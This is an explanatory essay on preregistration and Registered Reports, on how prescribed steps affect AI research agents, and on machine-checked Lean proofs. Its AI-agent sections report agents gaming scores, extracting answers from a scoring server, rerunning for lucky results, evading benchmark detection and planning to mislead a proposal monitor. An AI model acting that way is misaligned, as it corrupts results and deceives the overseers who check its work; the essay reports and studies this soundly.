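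The purpose of a preregistration is to separate two kinds of analysis. A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the researcher stated before seeing the results, while an exploratory analysis searches the data for new hypotheses. Confusing them makes chance findings look like successful predictions. If a treatment does nothing and a researcher tests it on 20 unrelated outcomes, the probability that at least one result will be significant at the 5% level is

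1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

Trying different analyses until one is significant is called p-hacking, and researchers can do it without realizing it. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a plan to measure self-esteem with a standard questionnaire. Unless the plan also explains how to combine the answers and handle missing ones, the researcher can still choose the scoring method that gives the best result.

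A Registered Report goes further by involving a journal before the results exist. Reviewers judge the research question and the proposed method, and if they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. After the study, the reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe an earlier version that the *European Journal of Parapsychology* introduced in the mid-1970s.

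### What critics object to

Some researchers fear that Registered Reports will stifle creativity, and others doubt that preregistration suits their kind of work. Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art* recounts a psychology conference at which speakers suggested that exploratory model building gains little or nothing from preregistration. Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, written by a researcher who develops computational models of learning and decision making, expresses similar reservations. Modelers may not know which comparison is worth making until several versions of a model have failed.

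Szollosi and colleagues make a different objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*. They argue that a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model closely matches the theory behind it, and that fixing the analysis in advance does little to improve a poor match. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will help researchers develop better theories. Suppose a researcher's theory is only that stress harms memory. The researcher could specify in advance every detail of an experiment in which stressed people memorize 20 words, but a negative result would barely count against the theory, because it makes no prediction about word lists.

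Defenders of preregistration reply that researchers can still run unplanned analyses as long as they label them. Nosek, Beck and colleagues argue in *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile* that these labels help readers judge how uncertain a finding is. Bakker and colleagues add that many important discoveries began as unexpected patterns in data, which researchers then tested on new data. Researchers who have no hypothesis but want to commit to a method can also preregister an exploratory analysis.

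This answers the worry about surprises well, at least for ordinary preregistration, but less completely for Registered Reports. Authors can add exploratory analyses at the end, but *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that they can make only minor changes to the agreed plan, and only with the editor's approval. So a researcher who thinks of a better experiment halfway through can't simply switch to it.

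The reply also doesn't address Szollosi and colleagues' point about theory. That point seems fair, although Lakens (2025), in lecture slides on preregistration, endorses the view that most criticism of it is "half-baked". *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, by Pick, Takola and colleagues, cites a survey in which researchers believed that preregistration greatly improved hypotheses, designs and analysis plans, but also made projects slightly longer and caused more stress. This is only weak evidence that their theories improved, because it relies on researchers' opinions about their own methods.

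### A detailed form or a blank page

Bakker and colleagues made the most direct comparison of structured and free-form plans, using preregistrations from the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers can register studies. The site's structured form had 26 questions, on subjects such as sample size, missing data and the statistical model. Its free-form alternative asked for a summary of the project and whether the researchers had already collected or looked at the data. Bakker and colleagues randomly selected 53 plans of each kind, but later dropped a structured one because its authors had withdrawn it.

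Two coders scored each plan on 29 choices that researchers could exploit after seeing their results. For example, a plan scored 0 on outliers if it didn't mention them, 1 if it mentioned them but left some room for interpretation, 2 if it defined exactly what an outlier was and what the researchers would do with it, and 3 if it also ruled out any other method.

The median score across all 29 choices was 0.81 for structured plans and 0.57 for free-form ones. A randomly chosen structured plan would score higher than a randomly chosen free-form one about three times out of four. But both kinds left most choices fairly open, and even the best structured plan averaged only 1.47 out of 3. The table gives average scores for some of the choices.

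| Choice | Free-form plans | Structured plans |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a significant result | 0.17 | 1.08 |
| How to handle missing data | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| How to handle outliers | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Which statistical model to use | 0.85 | 1.31 |
| Which direction the effect should take | 1.60 | 1.54 |
| Which estimation method and software to use | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Whether to switch to another main outcome | 0.00 | 0.00 |

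The form tended to help most with choices covered by a specific question, and did little for choices it left out, such as software. The zeros in the last row partly reflect strict scoring. Researchers could earn points there only by explicitly promising not to add another outcome, and most probably thought naming one was enough.

Structured plans scored significantly higher on 13 of the 29 choices, or on four after correcting for multiple comparisons. They scored significantly lower only on blinding, which seems to be a result of how the coders scored it. The coders usually marked blinding as "not applicable" when a free-form plan never mentioned it, but gave a zero to a structured plan that stated there would be no blinding.

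The researchers had chosen their own forms, so those who picked the structured one may already have been more careful. They also had a reason to complete it properly, because it made them eligible for one of 1,000 prizes of $1,000. Staff at the Center for Open Science, which ran the competition, checked that they had answered every question. Three of the paper's authors worked at the Center, and the coders could see which form each plan used. The form probably helped, since the gains were concentrated where it had specific questions, but some of the improvement may have come from the prize and the staff's checks.

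In the experiment, Bakker and colleagues measured how much freedom the plans left, but they did not measure what the researchers went on to discover or compare the plans with the finished papers.

### Registration without an analysis plan

Economists often register a trial without explaining how they will analyze it. The American Economic Association's registry requires only basic information, and about half of researchers attach the optional detailed analysis plan.

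*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomized trials in leading economics journals. Of these studies, 83 were registered before the trial ended, 44 of them with an analysis plan.

The team looked for a surplus of barely significant results. Dividing an estimated effect by its standard error gives a z-score, and a z-score beyond 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Without selective reporting, scores just above 1.96 should be about as common as scores just below it. A surplus just above suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance or that insignificant results went unpublished, but the method can't distinguish between the two.

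Registration by itself made no clear difference. Among results near the significance threshold, the share that was significant was about two percentage points lower in registered trials, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45). But the share was about 10 points lower in registered trials with an analysis plan than in those without one. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that in registered trials without a plan, a significant result was 2.09 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one, compared with 1.38 times as likely in those with a plan.

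It is unclear whether the detailed plan itself makes the difference, because trials with an analysis plan did not do significantly better than trials with no registration at all. If plans prevent selective reporting, trials with them should do better than both unregistered trials and trials registered without a plan. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that researchers who register may differ from those who don't in ways the study could not measure. They also found no benefit at the looser 10% significance level, and warn that analysis plans might work less well if journals made them compulsory.

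The team preregistered its study and still found something it had not planned to look for. Other researchers suggested comparing trials with and without analysis plans. The team ran the comparison, labeled it exploratory and made the result one of the paper's two main conclusions.

### Fewer positive results

Registered Reports produce far more negative results than ordinary papers do. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. According to the summary in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, 56% of the main results in the Registered Reports were negative, compared with 4% in the other papers.

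This doesn't mean that Registered Reports lead to fewer discoveries, because 96% is implausibly high. Suppose that half of all the hypotheses that psychologists test are true. If their studies detect a true effect 80% of the time and wrongly find a nonexistent one 5% of the time, the share of positive results should be

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%

Even if every hypothesis were true, these studies would find the effect only 80% of the time. Many of the positive results that disappear under the new format probably came from selective reporting.

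Some of the difference could also come from the kinds of studies researchers submit. A researcher who doubts a famous finding may choose a Registered Report to retest it, because the journal will publish the result even if the effect does not appear. O’Mahony (2023) notes in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* that about 58% of the Registered Reports in Scheel's sample were replications, compared with about 3% of the ordinary papers.

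O'Mahony made a larger comparison, matching each of 170 Registered Reports in psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary papers. On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a Registered Report and 78% of those in an ordinary paper. This gap is smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, but still large. Half of these Registered Reports included some kind of replication, compared with 31% of the ordinary papers, so replications may explain some of this gap too.

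The evidence for ordinary preregistration is much weaker. Several studies found fewer positive results or smaller effects in preregistered work, but they counted Registered Reports as preregistrations. Pick and colleagues found only one such comparison limited to ordinary preregistrations. That study, *Preregistration in practice*, gave no evidence that preregistration reduced p-hacking.

### Novelty and exploration

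Soderberg, Errington and colleagues tested whether Registered Reports are less original by recruiting 353 researchers to review 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers. Half of the ordinary papers had the same lead authors as the Registered Reports, and the rest covered similar topics in the same journals. Each reviewer rated one Registered Report and one ordinary paper. They judged the question and method before reading the results, so that an exciting finding could not influence those ratings.

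The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) reports that the Registered Reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria. They did much better on rigor of methods and analysis, but only slightly better on the novelty of the question and on whether the findings would inspire new research. For these two criteria, the results were also compatible with a small disadvantage. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* summarizes the same experiment as finding no difference in novelty or creativity.

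These ratings are good evidence against the idea that Registered Reports are dull, though the Center promotes the format and several of its staff worked on the experiment. Using the same lead authors removes some differences between researchers, but an author may still save the format for a project that is easy to plan. More importantly, the reviewers could rate only papers that existed. If a researcher gave up on an unusual idea because it was too hard to plan in advance, the comparison would not include it.

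O'Mahony found that about 75% of the Registered Reports included exploratory analysis, compared with 57% of the ordinary papers. Among papers that also tested a hypothesis, the figures were 71% and 43%. Researchers who committed to a plan evidently still did exploratory work outside it.

Researchers who used Registered Reports may not have explored more than others, however. In an ordinary paper, researchers can present an exploratory analysis as if they had planned it, and O'Mahony could count only the exploratory analyses they disclosed. Also, 29% of ordinary papers contained only exploratory analysis, compared with 18% of Registered Reports, which suggests that researchers with no hypothesis to test tend to choose the ordinary format.

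### Departures from the plan

Many researchers depart from their plans without saying so, as the COMPare team found in medical trials. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a similar study, in which Franco and colleagues examined psychology experiments whose questionnaires and data were public. About 40% of the published reports omitted at least one experimental condition, and about 70% omitted at least one outcome. The omitted outcomes were much more likely to be negative than the reported ones.

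In Brodeur and colleagues' sample, about a third of the results in registered papers concerned outcomes that the registration did not describe. Eight of the 83 papers reported no registered outcomes. Some registrations were too vague to show whether a paper had departed from them, since a phrase like "health outcomes" covers almost any medical measurement. Economics journals also have no general rule that authors must declare changes.

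Pick and colleagues cite several studies that found undisclosed changes to preregistered hypotheses or analyses, and suggest that these changes may explain why ordinary preregistration has had so little measurable effect. The researchers who made the changes were free to depart from their plans, but readers could not tell which results they had predicted.

Departures from the plan should be easier to spot in Registered Reports because reviewers see both the plan and the finished paper, as *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out. Other readers may not be able to compare the two. O'Mahony cites a 2018 study which found that most Registered Reports had a public plan, but very few were in a time-stamped form that authors could not edit.

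### A format for exploratory work

Some journals have created a separate format for research without a hypothesis. *Cortex*, for example, introduced Exploratory Reports a few years after Registered Reports. Authors can start from an open question and describe the patterns they find, without pretending to have predicted them. This seems a sensible answer to the critics who build models, since it doesn't force exploratory work into a plan. The format does not guarantee that the patterns are real, so someone still has to test them on new data.

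In human science, there is little sign that fixed plans make published work less original, and researchers who use them still report unplanned findings. Nobody has measured how many unusual projects they discourage. In all of these comparisons, researchers chose their own format, so the randomized trial of Registered Reports that Nosek (2022) proposed in *NSF Science of Science Proposal* would give much better evidence of the format's effect.

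## Do prescribed steps hold back AI researchers?

The effect of prescribed steps is easier to isolate in AI agents than in human researchers, because a developer can run copies of the same agent with and without the steps. The few comparisons so far are mostly small or informal, and several test other kinds of guidance, such as a suggested starting idea.

### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. They chose this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

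The score is the share of the gap between teacher and student that a method recovers:

score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after it learns from the teacher, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student accuracy of 64.6% would give a score of 0.23, and 79.4% would give 0.97.

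Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in total.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that these unlimited submissions effectively turned the test data into development data. Results on other tasks are better evidence that the agents made a real discovery. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging math answers and 0.47 on judging code, about double the human result on code. Another method scored 0.75 on math but worsened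 performance on code.

### A fixed workflow

Each agent had its own workspace and access to a forum for sharing findings, a code store and the scoring server. It could plan, analyze data and train models in any order. During development, the team had tried a fixed workflow in which agents proposed ideas, made a plan, wrote code, checked briefly that it ran, trained the model in full, analyzed the results and started again. The agents did worse with this workflow than with none.

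Wen and colleagues think the workflow pushed agents into full training runs before testing an idea's premise. Suppose an idea depends on the strong model preferring the same reply when the two replies swap places. An agent could probably check this on a few hundred examples in minutes, while training could take nearly two hours. The workflow's quick check apparently tested only whether the code ran. Agents without a workflow tended to test the premise with a small experiment first, and ran full training only if it held.

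This finding is much less secure than the scores. It comes from development logs, and the team neither published figures for it nor tested it at full scale. Wen and colleagues describe a consistent pattern across many runs, and according to Anthropic's summary, too much structure hurt progress badly, but readers can't check how large the loss was. The finding also concerns one workflow. A designer could add a step for testing the premise, but agents would then have to perform it even when an idea didn't need it.

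In the same logs, agents also made much less progress when they worked from a large pool of specific research ideas that the team had Claude write in advance. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing time they could have redirected after the first bad result.

The team also compared the agents' own judgment with an evolutionary search, which keeps and modifies ideas according to their scores. This kind of search might drop a promising idea because one badly chosen setting had made training unstable. An agent could find the fault in the training logs, correct the setting and test the idea again.

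### Vague directions

Some guidance helped. In the main experiment, each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or giving some training examples more weight. Another team of nine agents started without directions, improved more slowly, and finished at a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score.

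Variety seems to explain the difference. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into 11 families of methods, and used Shannon entropy to measure how widely the agents had spread out:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. H is 0 bits if all nine agents work in the same family, and log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if each works in a different one. The agents without directions soon concentrated in a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The agents with directions stayed more spread out.

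There was only one team of each kind, so chance may explain part of the gap. Still, a vague direction restricts an agent far less than a workflow does, because it suggests where to begin and leaves every later decision to the agent.

### Gamed scores and a production trial

The agents also used their freedom to raise scores in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. It told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher.
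- On code, agents wrote and ran tests to see whether a solution worked, which bypassed both the teacher and the student.
- An agent also grouped code solutions by the model that had probably written them, and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.
- In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation.
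- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. They changed one prediction, left the others alone and checked whether the score rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries. When submissions were limited, agents budgeted them more carefully, and the hacks subsided only at a limit of about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. A fixed workflow probably wouldn't have prevented the hacks either, since an agent can exploit a scoring server whatever order it works in.

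The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is and trains the student on corrected labels. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

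Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the large model's preferences was too crude. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

### A check before every run

Anthropic's next study, published in August 2026, required its agents to do much more before each experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Four other agents first wrote a shared literature survey. Teams of five then worked on each failure for up to 48 hours.

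For every method, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, ranked a few candidates and wrote a short paper about its first choice. The paper had fixed sections, including the motivation, related work with at least five references, the training objective, the data, the settings and a statement that the method followed the rules. The agent wrote it before training, so it contained no results. The system then froze the text so the agent couldn't revise its reasoning, as in a preregistration.

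One monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in substance or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. Any change to the code required new approval. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the judge compared papers with code only after the agents had finished.

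The agents evidently could still do good research under these requirements. For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Chen and colleagues never ran the agents without the papers or the monitors, so the study can't show how much time the requirements took up or how many ideas they kept the agents from pursuing.

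The cycle of proposing, writing, training and reporting looks similar to the workflow that did badly in April. The cycle may have done less harm because each method trained for only about 30 minutes, so a full run was a fairly quick test.

Restricting the methods themselves hurt results far more. When agents working on sycophancy could train the model however they liked, their best method closed 26.4% of the gap to a perfect score. When they had to use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, their best method closed only 4.5%, even though they could build almost any data they wanted. When they could also use a technique in which the model learns from a version of itself, the figure rose to 18.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. A template that fixed the training method in advance could have prevented most of the agents'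 progress.

A rule can also make agents explore more. Without one, they tended to settle on a technique that was already popular in the literature, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same technique. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added a judge that rejected proposals for not being surprising enough. They tried this on sycophancy and power seeking, and AI judges rated the winning method for each as more novel than the human proposals.

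The novel methods scored at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. In a separate audit with simulated conversations, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the one for sycophancy was worse.

### Cheating attempts

Another monitor read the transcripts after the runs and found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model hoping to score higher by chance, much as the Arcadia workers resubmitted identical text. In ten, the agent imitated a benchmark's format while trying to avoid detection. In eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed its proposal, for example by planning to describe a forbidden technique in more general terms. Some attempts fell into more than one group.

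Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues selected none of the 39 as a final result.

The count includes only the attempts the monitor caught. In its summary of the August study, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. The April study gave no comparable rate, so nobody can tell whether the checks reduced cheating.

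The August team had more success with a large model. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The result was promising given this strict limit, but Sonnet had optimized against the same kind of audit that produced the score.

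### Human starting ideas

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when an experienced researcher chooses where they start. They collected 30 proposals from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had each written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per proposal. The proposals covered seven of the failures.

On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours. The team acknowledges that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

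The more useful comparison was between 30 runs that began from a human proposal and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents with a proposal had to implement it faithfully before they could modify it, combine it with other techniques, or abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Both kinds of run reached similar scores.

One possible explanation is that a single idea makes a whole team think alike. Chen and colleagues tested this with three kinds of team, each run seven times, working on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. One kind received no human idea, another shared one idea, and the last received five different ideas, one per agent. The teams without human ideas had the highest average, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

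Five different ideas made the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, entropy was near 0.4 bits for all three kinds of team, roughly the value when ten of 11 recent methods come from the same family.

This result seems to conflict with April's finding that different starting points help, but that may be because the two studies gave different kinds of guidance. April's directions were vague, while each August proposal specified a training objective and a data source, and agents had to build it before trying anything else. There was already some evidence in April's development logs that specific ideas chosen in advance do harm. The August agents also used a newer model and began with a literature survey, so they may have needed less help. The August comparison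 had more runs, but neither study compared vague and specific human guidance on the same task.

In all of this work, agents also had a numerical score from which they could see fairly quickly whether an idea had worked. An agent with that feedback can choose its own steps with less risk, because a bad choice soon shows up in the score. Anthropic describes the April problem as unusually well suited to automation. Much of alignment research is fuzzy in Bowkis and colleagues' sense, and an agent without a reliable score could follow a bad idea for much longer.

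### With and without a code template

Sakana built its AI Scientist first with code templates and then without them. In the first version, a person supplies a working experiment, such as code that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The system proposes variations on this experiment and runs up to five tests in order.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) introduced the template-free version because the earlier system needed someone to write a new template for every topic and its experiments were often short-sighted. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions.

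| | Template-based | Template-free |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | A person writes an experiment for each topic | The system writes its own |
| Ideas | Variations on that experiment | Proposals on a broad theme |
| Experiments | Up to five, in order | Four stages, each with many branches |
| Success rate, according to the developers | High | Lower |
| Human peer review | Not submitted | One of three papers scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold |

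The template-free version still follows a prescribed workflow. It builds a basic prototype, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and then removes components to see which ones matter. The system tries many variations within each stage, and a model picks the best one to start the next. Each stage has a stopping rule. For example, the tuning stage ends when training is stable and the code runs on at least two datasets. If the main experiments finish much sooner than expected, the system suggests making them more complex. This rule seems questionable because a simple experiment may be the right one.

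The developers acknowledge that dropping the templates had a drawback. In a code repository note quoted by the blogger lovkush in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, they write that the template-free version "doesn't necessarily produce better papers", especially when a strong template is available. They attribute "high success rates" to the template-based version and "lower success rates" to its more exploratory successor, but give no numbers. According to lovkush, the note did not appear in the original announcement or the technical report.

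lovkush also points out that the template-free version's examples still included human-written code. This code was generic enough to suit many machine-learning questions, whereas the earlier templates were complete experiments on one topic. "Template-free" is therefore a slight exaggeration, but the newer system does have much more freedom to choose its subject.

There is little evidence on paper quality. With the organizers' permission, the team submitted three template-free papers to a 2025 workshop that accepted about 70% of submissions. One received an average score of 6.33 from human reviewers and would probably have been accepted if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. That paper reported that a proposed method for helping neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts did not work. The other two did not meet the workshop's standard for acceptance. The team's own reviewers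 judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

People picked out the most promising results at each stage, so one out of three is not a success rate. They chose papers that suited the workshop, had working code that matched the idea and were correctly formatted. The team did not submit any template-based papers for comparison. The versions also differ in their models and search methods, and the template-free system produced better papers when it could try more variations. Even if its papers were better on average, the search could be the reason rather than the missing template.

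The trade-off the developers describe is plausible, though. A working experiment gives an agent a reliable place to start, but it also determines most of the research question.

### Inheriting earlier failures

An agent can also receive a record of what others have tried without being told to follow it. This could save a lot of work, since failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost of the 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench tasks that Liu and colleagues analyzed. They tested whether the dead ends in their structured record help the next agent.

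The experiment used five RE-Bench tasks. Two agents worked on each task, both starting with the official solution and trying to beat its score. One had a paper-style description of the solution, while the other had the structured record, which included failures and partial successes from earlier runs. The team removed any earlier attempt that had beaten the official solution so that the agent couldn't copy it. Each run was limited to eight hours and $50.

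With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent that had the record made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On a task of solving programming problems in Rust, it started building a library of handwritten code after nine minutes. The other agent spent more than six hours rewording prompts before it had a similar idea. On another task, the agent without the record tried an approach after 19 minutes, gave up when it failed, and tried it again more than five hours later because it had forgotten the first attempt. The other agent's record listed that approach as a dead end.

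The agent with the record finished ahead on only three of the five tasks. One of the other two was to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor. The agent with the record had a score after 11 minutes and stuck with a design from the record. The other agent took 37 minutes to get a score, but ten minutes later it noticed that the input numbers were small enough to store in a compressed form. Nothing in the record suggested compressing them, and doing so led to a better final result.

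The other exception was a task to build a language model from a restricted set of operations. The agent with the record tried the alternative designs its record listed, but none of them beat a simpler design. The agent without the record spent all eight hours improving a single design and got a better result.

Liu and colleagues repeated these two tasks with the older and weaker Sonnet 4.5, and the results reversed. The agent with the record scored 0.27 on the first task and 0.73 on the second, compared with 0.64 and 1.03 for the agent without it (lower is better on both). The team concludes that a record helps most when it contains ideas the agent wouldn't have found alone. A stronger agent may choose from a list of old ideas and stop looking for new ones, even though nobody told it to follow the list.

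This is an attractive explanation, but it rests on very few runs. There was apparently one run per agent on each task, which makes ten with Sonnet 4.6 and four with Sonnet 4.5. If the record made no difference, the chance that the same side would start faster on all five tasks is

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 ≈ 0.06

Winning three of five tasks is about what chance would produce. The reversal with Sonnet 4.5 depends on two tasks, and another run of either model might have produced the opposite result. As in the team's question-answering and reproduction tests, the agent with the record also had information that the other agent lacked.

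If the pattern holds, old records could become less useful as models improve, since an approach that failed for a weaker model might work for a stronger one. Liu and colleagues suggest either labeling each failure with the kind of model that produced it, so that a later agent can discount it, or hiding parts of the record from capable agents. An agent could also spend its first hour without the record and consult it only after writing down its own ideas.

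## What does machine-checked proof show about strict final formats?

A template can be very strict about the finished product while leaving every step of the research open. The strictest final format in use is a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical argument. In October and November 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs of several famous conjectures, and the people who examined the proofs described what they still had to check themselves.

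### What the checker guarantees

Consider the proof that two even numbers have an even sum. If the numbers are 2m and 2n, then

2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

which is a multiple of 2. In Lean, each step must follow from a definition, a rule of logic or a theorem that Lean has already checked. If the author wrote 2(m − n) by mistake, no rule would lead there from 2m + 2n, and Lean would reject the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim of formal proof as taking expertise and persuasion out of the process. A referee may trust a famous author who writes "it is easy to see", but Lean needs the missing steps.

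A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects proofs in Lean. It can have bugs, and AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that some people wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked.

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, so that a false proof would have to pass all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that the mathematics it accepts is consistent, assuming that set theory is. A fault in the compiler could still undermine con-leche, so the developers also made a version in another programming language.

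### Does the theorem say what its author meant?

No checker can verify that the theorem proved is the one the author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

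An author tends to notice a mistake that makes a formal statement false, because the proof fails. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous because the proof can still succeed. For example, if a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally covered only exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a proof based on an argument Fermat knew.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's proof that a basic version of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians examined the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission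 passed. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues said their main work was checking that the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

Checking definitions can take a lot of reading. The company Axiom Math produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and nobody seems to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom proved the theorem, since a wrong entry in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

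*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports formalizing mathematics on a large scale but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. It came with a four-page note but no paper, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

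The next day, Lean's users and developers certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out how they answered four questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
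| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to a separate file containing the statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

The proof could be checked in a day because people had already written the formal statement, which was the part that needed judgment. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that wrote it, well before anyone had a proof. Programs checked the rest. Reading the code at one line per second without stopping would take a person 197 days, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checking program took about 28 minutes.

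Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also had the computer list every axiom the results depend on, because an author could slip in an unproved assumption as an axiom. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms.

On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a rewritten proof in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The theorem statements were identical to the originals, so nobody had to reinterpret them. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels, and all accepted it.

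The shorter proof adds little certainty, because the original had already passed and the new one rewrites the same argument, but it is much easier to check. Xena reports that an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and that Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. The compact Riemann proof has 794 files instead of 175,187, so more people can probably check it on their own machines.

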